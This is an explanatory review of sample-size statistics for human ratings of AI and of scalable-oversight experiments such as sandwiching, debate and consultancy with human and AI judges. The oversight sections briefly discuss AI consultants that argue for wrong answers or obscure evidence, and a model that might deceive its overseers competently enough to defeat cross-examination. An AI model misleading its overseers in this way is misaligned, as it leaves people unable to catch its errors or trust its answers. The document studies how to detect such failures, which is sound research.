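For accuracy, the best design usually had one or two ratings per item. More ratings make the majority answer clearer for both models, which hides model B's noise, and leave less money for items. For total variation, one rating per item is nearly useless, because a single answer can't show whether opinion was split 60–40 or 95–5. The usual three to five ratings are therefore a poor compromise, often more than a majority vote needs and far fewer than it takes to measure disagreement. Korn and Welty advise that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

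The largest numbers of ratings per item in the table deserve some suspicion. A budget of 500 labels with 80 ratings per item covers six conversations, and 250 labels with 240 ratings per item cover a single tweet. This can work in the simulation because the added noise affects every item, so almost any item will show it. A real model may be fine on most subjects but fail on medical questions, and six conversations could easily miss those. The advice also depends on the statistical test. For total variation, many ratings per item gave the lowest p-values, but the narrowest confidence intervals generally came with ten ratings per item or fewer.

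In these simulations, models predict human ratings and give as many answers per item as there are human ratings, so some of the benefit may come from the extra model answers. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt the method to people's ratings of chatbot responses, but the best numbers of raters and items for preference comparisons could be quite different.

### Tracking raters across items

Both simulations treated every rating as independent of the ratings on other items, as if each rater had judged only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by using a bootstrap. A bootstrap treats existing data as a stand-in for the population and draws many new data sets from it, with replacement, to see how much a result varies.

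For DICES, they compared two ways of drawing the data.

1. In the untracked version, they drew a set of conversations and then drew raters afresh for each conversation. A strict rater might appear in one conversation and be absent from the next.
2. In the tracked version, they drew a set of conversations and one set of raters, and kept each rater's verdicts on all of those conversations. If the draw happened to include many strict raters, their strictness affected the whole data set.

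The multi-level bootstrap that tracks raters matches how studies work, since the same raters normally judge many items. With 5,000 labels, 40 ratings per conversation and 30% of model B's answers altered at random, tracking raters raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, so the same number of labels gave a result only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Tracking mattered more when the models were closer. With 20% of B's answers altered, accuracy distinguished the models at 25,000 labels in the untracked version, but not at any budget up to 50,000 in the tracked version.

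The toxic-comment data have another common structure, in which one small group of people rates a batch of 20 comments and a different group rates the next. When Pandita and colleagues kept these batches together, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure based on the average distance between the models' and people's answers.

| Data set | Share of B's answers altered | Measure | Labels needed, ratings treated as independent | Labels needed, raters or batches kept together |
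|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 20% | Accuracy | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES | 20% | Average distance | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments | 30% | Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments | 20% | Accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The budgets are approximate, because the researchers tested only a few sizes between 100 and 50,000. DICES also contains only about 43,000 rater-conversation pairs, so the largest simulated data sets must repeat some of them. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, because it follows from the variance formula. Making this correction requires data that identify which ratings came from the same person, which many public data sets omit.

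### Why differences between groups need larger samples

A study large enough to show which of two methods people prefer on average is often far too small to show whether two groups of people differ in their preferences. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

Andrew Gelman explains the problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose *N* people take part in an experiment, half receive each of two treatments, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of *σ*. The estimated average effect has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. To see whether the effect differs between two equally sized groups, such as younger and older people, researchers must estimate the effect in each group and subtract one from the other. This difference has a standard error of 4*σ*/√*N*,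 twice as large.

The difference between groups is also likely to be smaller than the average effect. Gelman assumes it is half as large. For example, an average effect of 20 points might be 15 in one group and 25 in the other. With half the signal and twice the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a quarter. Restoring it takes 16 times as many people, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

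A study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. A group difference half the size of that effect is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, because its standard error is twice as large, and the study has a 10% chance of detecting it. Estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times the true difference, because only unusually large estimates can be significant.

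The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the difference. If the effects in the two groups are 10 and 30 points, estimating the difference requires four times the sample needed to estimate the average effect. If one group shows no effect and the other shows 40 points, the same sample is enough for both. Differences that extreme seem less likely for chatbot preferences, where the studies covered earlier mostly found broad overlap between groups.

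### A worked sample-size calculation

Suppose a developer expects people to prefer a new method to an old one in 60% of comparisons, and wants 80% power to show that the true figure isn't 50%. For answers that are close to evenly split, the variance of a single comparison is about 0.25. The required number of independent comparisons is 2.8² times this variance, divided by the square of the effect:

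7.84 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196

The developer also wants to know whether the win rate differs between younger and older raters. With *N* comparisons split equally between the groups, the variance of the difference is 4 × 0.25/*N*, or 1/*N*, so the required number is 7.84 divided by the square of the gap. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes 784 independent comparisons, and detecting a gap of five points, such as 57.5% against 62.5%, takes 3,136, which is 16 times the original 196.

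Real raters make more than one comparison each. With 20 comparisons per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each rater's 20 comparisons give as much information as about 10.3 independent ones. At that correlation, a rater can't provide the equivalent of more than 1/0.05 = 20 independent comparisons, however many they make.

| What the study should detect | Independent comparisons | Raters, at 20 comparisons each | Fewest raters possible |
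|---|---|---|---|
| A 60% win rate overall | 196 | 20 | 10 |
| A 10-point gap between two equal groups | 784 | 78 | 40 |
| A five-point gap between two equal groups | 3,136 | 306 | 158 |

A team of 40 contractors is therefore large enough to establish the overall preference. If the team were split evenly by age, it could just about detect a 10-point gap between the age groups, but only if each person made a very large number of comparisons. It could not reliably detect a five-point gap, however many comparisons each person made. All these figures are minimums because they leave out variation between prompts.

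Comparing two groups takes even more raters when one group is small. If one group makes up 10% of the raters instead of half, the total has to be about 2.8 times as large, so detecting a five-point gap would take roughly 850 raters. The developer can avoid this by recruiting equal numbers from both groups, but weighting the overall average back to the population then loses some precision.

### Subgroups in a real safety data set

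Even a heavily rated data set like DICES can have too few raters in each group to measure precisely how much the groups differ on a single conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes one conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the data are good evidence that the groups differ on this conversation, but the true gap in the populations these raters represent could be anywhere from about 7 to 61 points. Detecting a 10-point gap on a single conversation would take about 390 raters in each group.

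Movva and colleagues used DICES to test whether GPT-4 agrees more with some groups of raters than with others. They divided the raters into ten groups by race and gender. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the group labels 5,000 times and recalculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average rating. For Latina raters, 99% of the shuffled correlations fell between 0.44 and 0.64. Every group's real correlation fell within its own 99% range.

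DICES is too small to show whether GPT-4 agrees equally well with all ten groups or noticeably better with some. Yet earlier researchers had found significant differences in how the same groups rate safety. A data set can be large enough to show that groups judge differently but too small to show that a model agrees less with one of them.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) did find such a difference. It tests whether an AI judge preserves the signal that human raters share. Four AI judges passed when the researchers drew panels from all the DICES raters, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed in the Latinx group. The paper concludes that the pooled test hid a misalignment with this group. That may be right, but the three failures are not independent evidence, because all three judges were compared with the same small set of Latinx raters. A few unusual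 raters in that set could have caused every failure. Repeating the test with new Latinx raters would be a much better check than adding more AI judges.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing each group separately when they should compare the groups with each other. Suppose 60 of 100 younger raters and 57 of 100 older raters prefer a new method. Only the younger group's result is significantly different from 50%, and only just, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that only younger people prefer the method. The gap between the groups is three points, with a margin of error of about 14, which is no evidence of a difference. It is not good evidence of similarity either, since the data would also be consistent with a gap of 10 points.

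### What a larger sample cannot repair

All these calculations deal with sampling error, the chance variation between samples from the same source. Homan and colleagues point out that significance tests don't account for sampling bias, which arises when the source differs from the target population.

A larger sample can make a biased result more misleading. Suppose 60% of a crowdwork platform's members prefer a new method, but only 52% of a company's customers do. A study of 100 members, with one comparison each, would typically report about 60% with a margin of error of about 10 points, a range that includes the customers' 52%. With 10,000 members, the margin would shrink to about one point, and the range would no longer include the customers' figure.

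More people can't correct faults in the task either, such as missing response options or ratings collected before the outcome is known.

Errors that raters share don't average out. If 20 of 100 equally busy raters paste every comparison into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they act as one rater who supplies 20% of the labels. The effective number of raters, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of labels, is then about 21. Recruiting thousands more raters would not raise this number above 25 if a fifth of them also used that chatbot. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if the chatbot's preferences are like those of a randomly chosen person.

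Participant pools are also a sample, and most studies have only one. If the average unsafe rating varied between pools with a standard deviation of five points, a study of a single pool would have a margin of error of at least ±10 points as an estimate of the average across pools, no matter how many raters and items it had. Using four pools would halve that margin. A study of one pool can't estimate how much pools vary, so its published margin of error leaves this uncertainty out.

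## What oversight experiments show about human judges

Oversight experiments compare judges' answers with known correct ones, so the results depend on what the judges know and already believe. They also depend on the AI being overseen, since a person who catches one model's mistakes may miss those of a better model.

### Early experiments

Most of these studies use a design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert judges the work of an AI that is better at the task, and an expert's answers serve as the answer key. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used this design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), where people could question a chatbot before answering items from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. People with the chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. The original data contain about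 400 assisted conversations for each test.

Two later studies created the gap between judge and AI by letting the debaters read a passage that the judge could not: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges in both studies were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues' non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy after debate. Judges in that study also agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

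Hiding a text from the judge gives researchers precise control over what the judge knows, but it creates an unusual kind of ignorance. Giving the judge the passage would remove most of the difficulty, whereas a person overseeing a more capable AI may have all the documents and still not follow the reasoning. How an experiment puts the judge at a disadvantage affects its results. In earlier experiments where participants lacked full access to the text, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and hid nothing from them, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

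### Questions that judges cannot answer alone

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on subjects they knew very little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Study 1 had 192 UK participants from Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 97%. The researchers had planned to recruit only people who had taken a reasoning test and had no professional experience in law or medicine. But so many participants dropped out that the researchers admitted any UK Prolific member who met the approval threshold and had a computer.

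Each participant answered four questions, one per subject, each with two possible answers.

1. The participant guessed and gave a probability for each answer.
2. Half of the participants read two arguments by the chatbot, GPT-3.5, one for each answer.
3. Everyone questioned the chatbot freely. They knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Asked directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.
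4. The participant gave a final answer and probability.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The chatbot alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better to copy its answers. Those who read the two opposing arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant.

The published counts imply that participants lowered their overall accuracy by not always copying the chatbot. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the chatbot had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. To reach 71% overall, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. Departing from the chatbot's answers therefore added about 9 percentage points to their overall accuracy on the questions it got wrong and took away about 13 on those it got right.

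Twenty of the 72 successes involved little oversight, because the chatbot had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and the participant only had to believe it. In 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several exchanges, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

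Reading both arguments did help judges when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had not committed to this exploratory comparison in advance, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The benefit barely showed in the overall score because the chatbot was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. It would show even less with a more accurate model, even though the purpose of a judge is to catch the model's errors.

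Study 2 used more committed people and gave them far more time. The researchers recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the UK through Upwork, all of whom had done a shorter version of the task promptly and cooperatively. Over several weeks they answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right. With each answer, half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it.

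The suggested questions made no significant difference. The group that received them averaged 73% and the other group 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the result is more informative about weak guidance than about guidance in general.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their searches, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer often contains several true statements, and verifying each one may have made participants trust the conclusion more.

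Another ten freelancers answered the questions using web searches but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's answer made strong and weak judges perform more alike. If so, choosing better judges may help less than expected when they see the AI's answer first.

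### Why the gap between judge and model matters

Bowman and colleagues found that people and a chatbot together beat the chatbot alone, and Recchia and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that Bowman's participants already knew some of the answers. A person can then answer the questions they know and copy the chatbot on the rest.

Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, recognises which ones these are, and copies the model elsewhere. If *e* is the model's error rate on the questions the judge knows, then

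gain over the model alone = *k* × *e*

The table gives this gain in percentage points.

| Share of answers the judge knows | Model wrong on 30% of them | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 0.5 |

The judge in this example never evaluates an argument or detects an error by questioning the model. Researchers would still record a success for oversight, and its size would depend on whom they recruited and which model they used. Repeating the experiment with new people from the same pool would confirm the result, but repeating it with a much better model would not, because the judges, though no worse than before, would know fewer things that the model didn't.

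Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this rule in Bowman's data. On the factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up with the wrong one sent 5.6. In a second set of conversations, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the chatbot, longer conversations should have gone better. One would expect short conversations from people who either knew the answer or accepted the chatbot's.

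The evidence is suggestive but indirect. People probably also talk longer about harder questions, which alone could produce the pattern even if talking helped. The reading test, where people with the chatbot also beat the chatbot alone, showed no such pattern. Prior knowledge therefore seems to explain part of Bowman's result, mainly the part about facts.

Research on other kinds of human-AI teamwork fits this account. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Teams lost accuracy on decisions and gained on creating content.

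Scalable oversight concerns decisions in which the AI is more capable than the human, and this combination fared worst. The average does not reliably predict how any particular method will perform, though, because the experiments covered many kinds of task, most did not involve debate, and those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

The gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system also matters in tests where both are AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

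### Debate before judges who disagree about COVID-19

Judges can also start with firm beliefs that are wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited Americans with opposing views of COVID-19 and asked them to judge whether claims about it were true, including one that cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The AI debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could question them over three rounds but could not look at the sources.

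The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific and shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent. They kept 68, of whom 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. These 68 people completed 448 consultancy sessions. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 51 completed 448 debate sessions.

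| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. This is encouraging, because an oversight method that worked only for people who already trusted the scientific consensus would be of limited use. Rahman and colleagues report that debate had a larger advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges (15 points) than among sceptics (5 points). But the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13), so the study does not establish that debate helps one group more.

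The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy has a more serious weakness. The debate judges were a hand-picked subset of the consultancy judges, and they had already practised on several claims. Better judges and more practice could each have raised the debate scores. Judges began both sets of sessions with similar accuracy, which suggests the chosen judges did not know much more about COVID-19. But the researchers had chosen them for how they handled arguments, the skill that debate requires. Randomly assigning all 68 people to start with debate or consultancy would have avoided the problem.

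The 448 debate sessions came from only 51 people, so the result is less precise than it would be if each session had come from a different person. The researchers also excluded most of the people they surveyed, partly for unclear or inconsistent answers, so even with perfect randomisation the result would apply most directly to articulate people with definite views.

### How often the consultant is right

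The advantage of debate over consultancy depends on how often the researchers have the consultant argue for the truth. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the consultant did so in about half the sessions. Their published figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. These rates are close to the 82% and 37.5% in Recchia's Study 1, although the two studies used different people, questions and models.

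If judges kept responding in the same way, their accuracy after consultancy would depend on the share *q* of sessions in which the consultant was right:

accuracy = 84*q* + 37(1 − *q*)

If the consultant is right 50% of the time, judges are about 60% accurate, as in the experiment. If it is right 70% of the time, their accuracy is about 70%, the same as after debate, and at 90% it is about 79%. This calculation is rough, since people might trust a more reliable consultant more, but it shows that a ten-point advantage for debate could disappear without any change in the judges.

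Researchers make consultants wrong half the time so that they can learn as much about errors as about correct answers. This design also represents an AI whose advice is no better than a coin toss. But in ordinary use, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is usually the one the model considers best. An experiment that copies this arrangement is called open consultancy, and both of Recchia's studies used a form of it. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which another method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

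The right base rate of AI errors for an experiment depends on its purpose. Someone who worries about an AI that deliberately misleads its overseers should care most about judges' accuracy when the AI is wrong, and debate's advantage there may be large. Finding out whether debate would reduce everyday errors requires a realistic error rate. Studies can serve both purposes by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

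### Debate about unfamiliar technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each judge only one debate, so practice could not affect the result. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants came from Prolific, spoke English as their first language and had approval rates of at least 95%. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and randomly dropping others to balance the groups.

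Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. The researchers called those who answered correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and aimed for similar numbers of each. Participants then chose between two specific statements. After either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy acting as a consultant, they chose again.

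The 507 participants were split across five conditions, so each result comes from about 100 people. The paper gives the first three group sizes below, and its percentages imply the other two. The five sizes add up to 493, which is 14 fewer than the stated total. Participants in the last two conditions later discussed the debate, but the table shows their accuracy before the discussion.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
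|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later discussed with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

In the headline result, the share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The rise comes from 23 judges who changed their minds, 19 towards the right answer and four away from it. The 92 judges in this group also started with a lower share of right answers than any other group, so they had more errors to correct.

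Combining them with the two discussion groups, who had done the same thing up to that point, gives a better estimate. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points, with a margin of error of five to six points. This increase is smaller than the headline figure but is based on more than three times as many people.

It is less certain here that debate works better than consultancy, because only 80 people saw the consultant. Their accuracy fell by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so consultancy could plausibly have helped nearly as much as debate did. Using the combined estimate, debate raised accuracy by about 13 points more than consultancy did, with a margin of error of about 15. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate, which is a good reason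 not to judge oversight by how confident people are.

Discussion after the debate also raised judges' confidence without improving their accuracy. Combining judges' separate votes worked better. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

### Whether the lesson carries over to related questions

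In one of Carro's conditions, people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. For example, someone might learn from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners had existed, which could help them judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Whether a debate helps people answer related questions matters for oversight because nobody could hold a debate about every output.

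Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%) on a different question asked afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, but their data do not establish this. The corrected p-value was 1.0, and even without correction the later accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, since guessing would fairly often produce at least 52 correct answers out of 89.

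Accuracy was almost the same whether judges answered the debated question or a related one. But the margin of error on that comparison was about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with complete transfer and with none. An experiment would need about 300 judges to have a good chance of distinguishing 58% accuracy from guessing.

### What the two debate studies agree on

Debate improved people's accuracy in both studies, even though the studies used different topics, models and formats, so together they provide better evidence than either does alone. The final accuracy of Rahman's judges (70%) and Carro's (58–59%) cannot be compared directly, because Rahman's judges started higher, could question the debaters, and had each passed a long selection process.

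Rahman's mistaken judges were sceptics with a set of connected beliefs about a subject they had lived through, whereas Carro's had picked the wrong answer to a question that many had probably never considered. In the main debate condition, the accuracy of Carro's mistaken judges on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than guessing. Neither study shows how debate would affect someone whose job or reputation depended on the mistaken belief.

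### AI judges as substitutes for people

Researchers often replace human judges with a weaker AI. This is a reasonable way to learn whether weak AI models can supervise stronger ones, but a riskier way to predict what people would do.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, most AI judges did not gain from debate as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% afterwards, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models answered most questions correctly before the debates, so there was little room for debate to improve their accuracy.

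To imitate mistaken people, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8%, whereas people with mistaken beliefs improved. When half of the judges were given true beliefs and half false ones, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, fairly close to the average human gain. Whether AI judges appear to respond to debate much as people do therefore depends on which model is tested.

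Instructing a model to hold a belief may also be a poor imitation of real belief. The models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model may have stuck to the false belief because it was following the first instruction, not because the debate failed to persuade it.

In Rahman's results, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people after debate (69.8% against 70.1%) but often made different mistakes, so its similar accuracy does not show that it can replace human judges. It gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently would agree in about 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

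Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of individual participants. Its accuracy after debate rose to as much as 78.5%, higher than that of the people it was meant to imitate. These personas may make it a better judge, but it was no better as a substitute for the participants, because it agreed with them no more often than before.

AI judges remain useful as an inexpensive way to discard ideas. A researcher could try twenty versions of a debate on several AI models, then test the most promising with people. This selection would be tentative, because a format that helps people might fail with every model tested. Researchers still have to recruit people to measure the size of the effect on them.

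### From paid participants to professional overseers

Few of the judges in these experiments resemble the people who may eventually oversee important AI work, such as engineers, doctors, auditors or trained staff at an AI company. The closest comparison is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Before granting one in a debt case, court staff in Los Angeles check that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements.

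Researchers built an assistant that recommends a verdict on each requirement and highlights the supporting lines in the file, then tested it with 66 law students on real cases. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that needed a long search through the documents.

| Study | Judges | What one decision involved |
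|---|---|---|
| Recchia, Study 1 | 192 Prolific participants | About 7 minutes with a chatbot |
| Recchia, Study 2 | 106 Upwork freelancers | About 20 minutes of online research |
| Rahman | 68 Prolific participants, 51 of them in debates | About 11 minutes with one or two AIs |
| Carro, main debate condition | 92 Prolific participants | Reading a debate of up to 600 words |
| Worledge | 66 law students | Checking requirements in a file averaging 55 pages |

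The legal study succeeded under favourable conditions. The students were trained to read such documents but lacked time to find the right line, and once the assistant had highlighted it, they could check it themselves. A layperson asking a chatbot about surgery lacks the equivalent training. The result therefore supports giving competent reviewers AI tools that cite evidence much more strongly than it supports having people review work they could not understand even with the evidence in front of them. The 6.0% figure compares assisted with unassisted students, so it does not measure how much the students added to the assistant's own accuracy.

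Court staff might gain more or less than the students did. The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case, while the students could spend far longer. With so little time, staff should benefit more from help with searching, but they may also be more tempted to accept a recommendation without opening the file.

The other studies have not yet found a clear benefit from professional experience. In Recchia's Study 2, freelancers who had worked or trained in law or medicine were no more accurate than the rest. Of the 116 people in the study, including the unassisted group, only 10 had a legal background and 16 a medical one, and each person answered questions in all four subjects, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage in one subject.

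Higher stakes did not help much either, at least at the scale of an online study. In Study 1, telling people about a possible £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference. In Study 2, the researchers offered later participants $15 for each correct answer and more time for research. Few used the extra time, and average accuracy stayed at about 75%. An auditor who could lose a licence, or an engineer whose employer wants a product released on time, faces pressures that a bonus of this kind cannot reproduce, and those pressures would push in opposite directions.

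Overseers also know things about the AI that experimenters try to hide from judges. Someone asked to check whether a company's best model is safe will probably expect it to be competent and may guess what it would claim. Recchia and colleagues argue that this expectation could bias a judge in the same way as seeing the model's answer, even in a debate designed to be neutral.

The rarity of errors may be the largest difference. Participants in Recchia's studies saw a wrong answer on a quarter of the questions, and those in the consultancy experiments on about half. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred cases, a reviewer who checks 48 of its answers has a 62% chance of seeing no error at all (0.99⁴⁸). People who rarely find errors may stop looking carefully. Testing this would require professional staff to review a long series of ordinary outputs, with a few known errors hidden among them, over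 weeks of normal work.

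## When an effect found in one sample holds in another

An effect measured in one participant pool can hold for different people if they respond in the same way. Social scientists have checked how often this happens by repeating experiments on very different samples. Their results help predict which findings about AI feedback will hold for other people.

### The transfer condition

Apart from chance error, an effect measured in an unrepresentative sample differs from the effect in the target population only if the effect depends on something that differs between the two. Suppose group A makes up 80% of a participant pool but 50% of the target population, and group B makes up the rest of both. Researchers measure how many percentage points a new method adds to the share of satisfied users.

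| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Effect in the pool | Effect in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| +10 | +2 | +8.4 | +6 |
| +10 | −10 | +6 | 0 |

In the second row, the study exaggerates the benefit but gets its direction right. In the third, a developer would see a gain of six points and adopt the method, although it does nothing for the target population on average and makes satisfaction fall in half of it. With two groups, the error is

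(A's share of the pool − A's share of the target) × (effect in A − effect in B)

This gives 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points in the second row and 0.3 × 20 = 6 points in the third.

A more general formula covers any number of groups, including ones that nobody has measured. Let *s* be a person's chance of entering the sample divided by the average chance in the target population. Then

error = correlation between *s* and the effect × standard deviation of *s* × standard deviation of the effect

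In the second row, *s* is 1.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The effects have a standard deviation of 4 and the correlation is 1, so the error is again 2.4. The error is zero if recruitment is even, if everyone responds alike, or if whatever brings people into the sample is unrelated to how they respond.

Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, points out that people who volunteer for studies may start with unusual opinions without biasing the estimate of an effect. MTurk workers, for instance, are more liberal than the American public, but this matters only if liberals respond differently to the treatment. If researchers have measured the characteristic responsible for such a difference, they can correct for it by weighting the groups.

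### Two warnings about overgeneralising

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned that behavioural scientists were drawing conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. One of their examples is a visual illusion in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion barely affected San foragers in the Kalahari.

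The illusion is a contrast, so it is direct evidence that an effect can fail to transfer. Some of the paper's other examples compare levels, such as how much money people offer a stranger in a bargaining game. These examples show that populations behave differently, but not that a change in the game would affect them differently.

In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni extended the warning to everything else an experiment holds fixed, such as its materials and setting. He discusses a replication in which over 2,000 people watched a video of a robbery and later tried to identify the robber, some after describing the robber's face. They all watched the same video, so even this large sample provided little evidence about other faces and crimes.

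### Twenty-eight findings in 36 countries

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They ran each experiment in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 experiments (54%) again produced a significant effect in the original direction. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats.

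The size of an effect depended more on the experiment than on where the researchers ran it. Klein and colleagues also compared WEIRD samples with less WEIRD ones and found little difference. Most of the failures to replicate therefore don't seem to involve effects that exist in one culture but not in another.

Some of this consistency is less informative than it seems, because an effect that is absent everywhere can't vary between samples. Effects differed significantly between samples in 11 of the 28 experiments, and in ten of those 11 the overall effect was not close to zero. So real effects often varied, though usually only slightly. For eight experiments, the standard deviation of the true effect between samples was about 0.1. With that much variation, an effect that averages 0.5 would be between 0.3 and 0.7 in nearly all samples, but one that averages 0.15 would be between −0.05 and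 0.35, and could reverse direction in a few.

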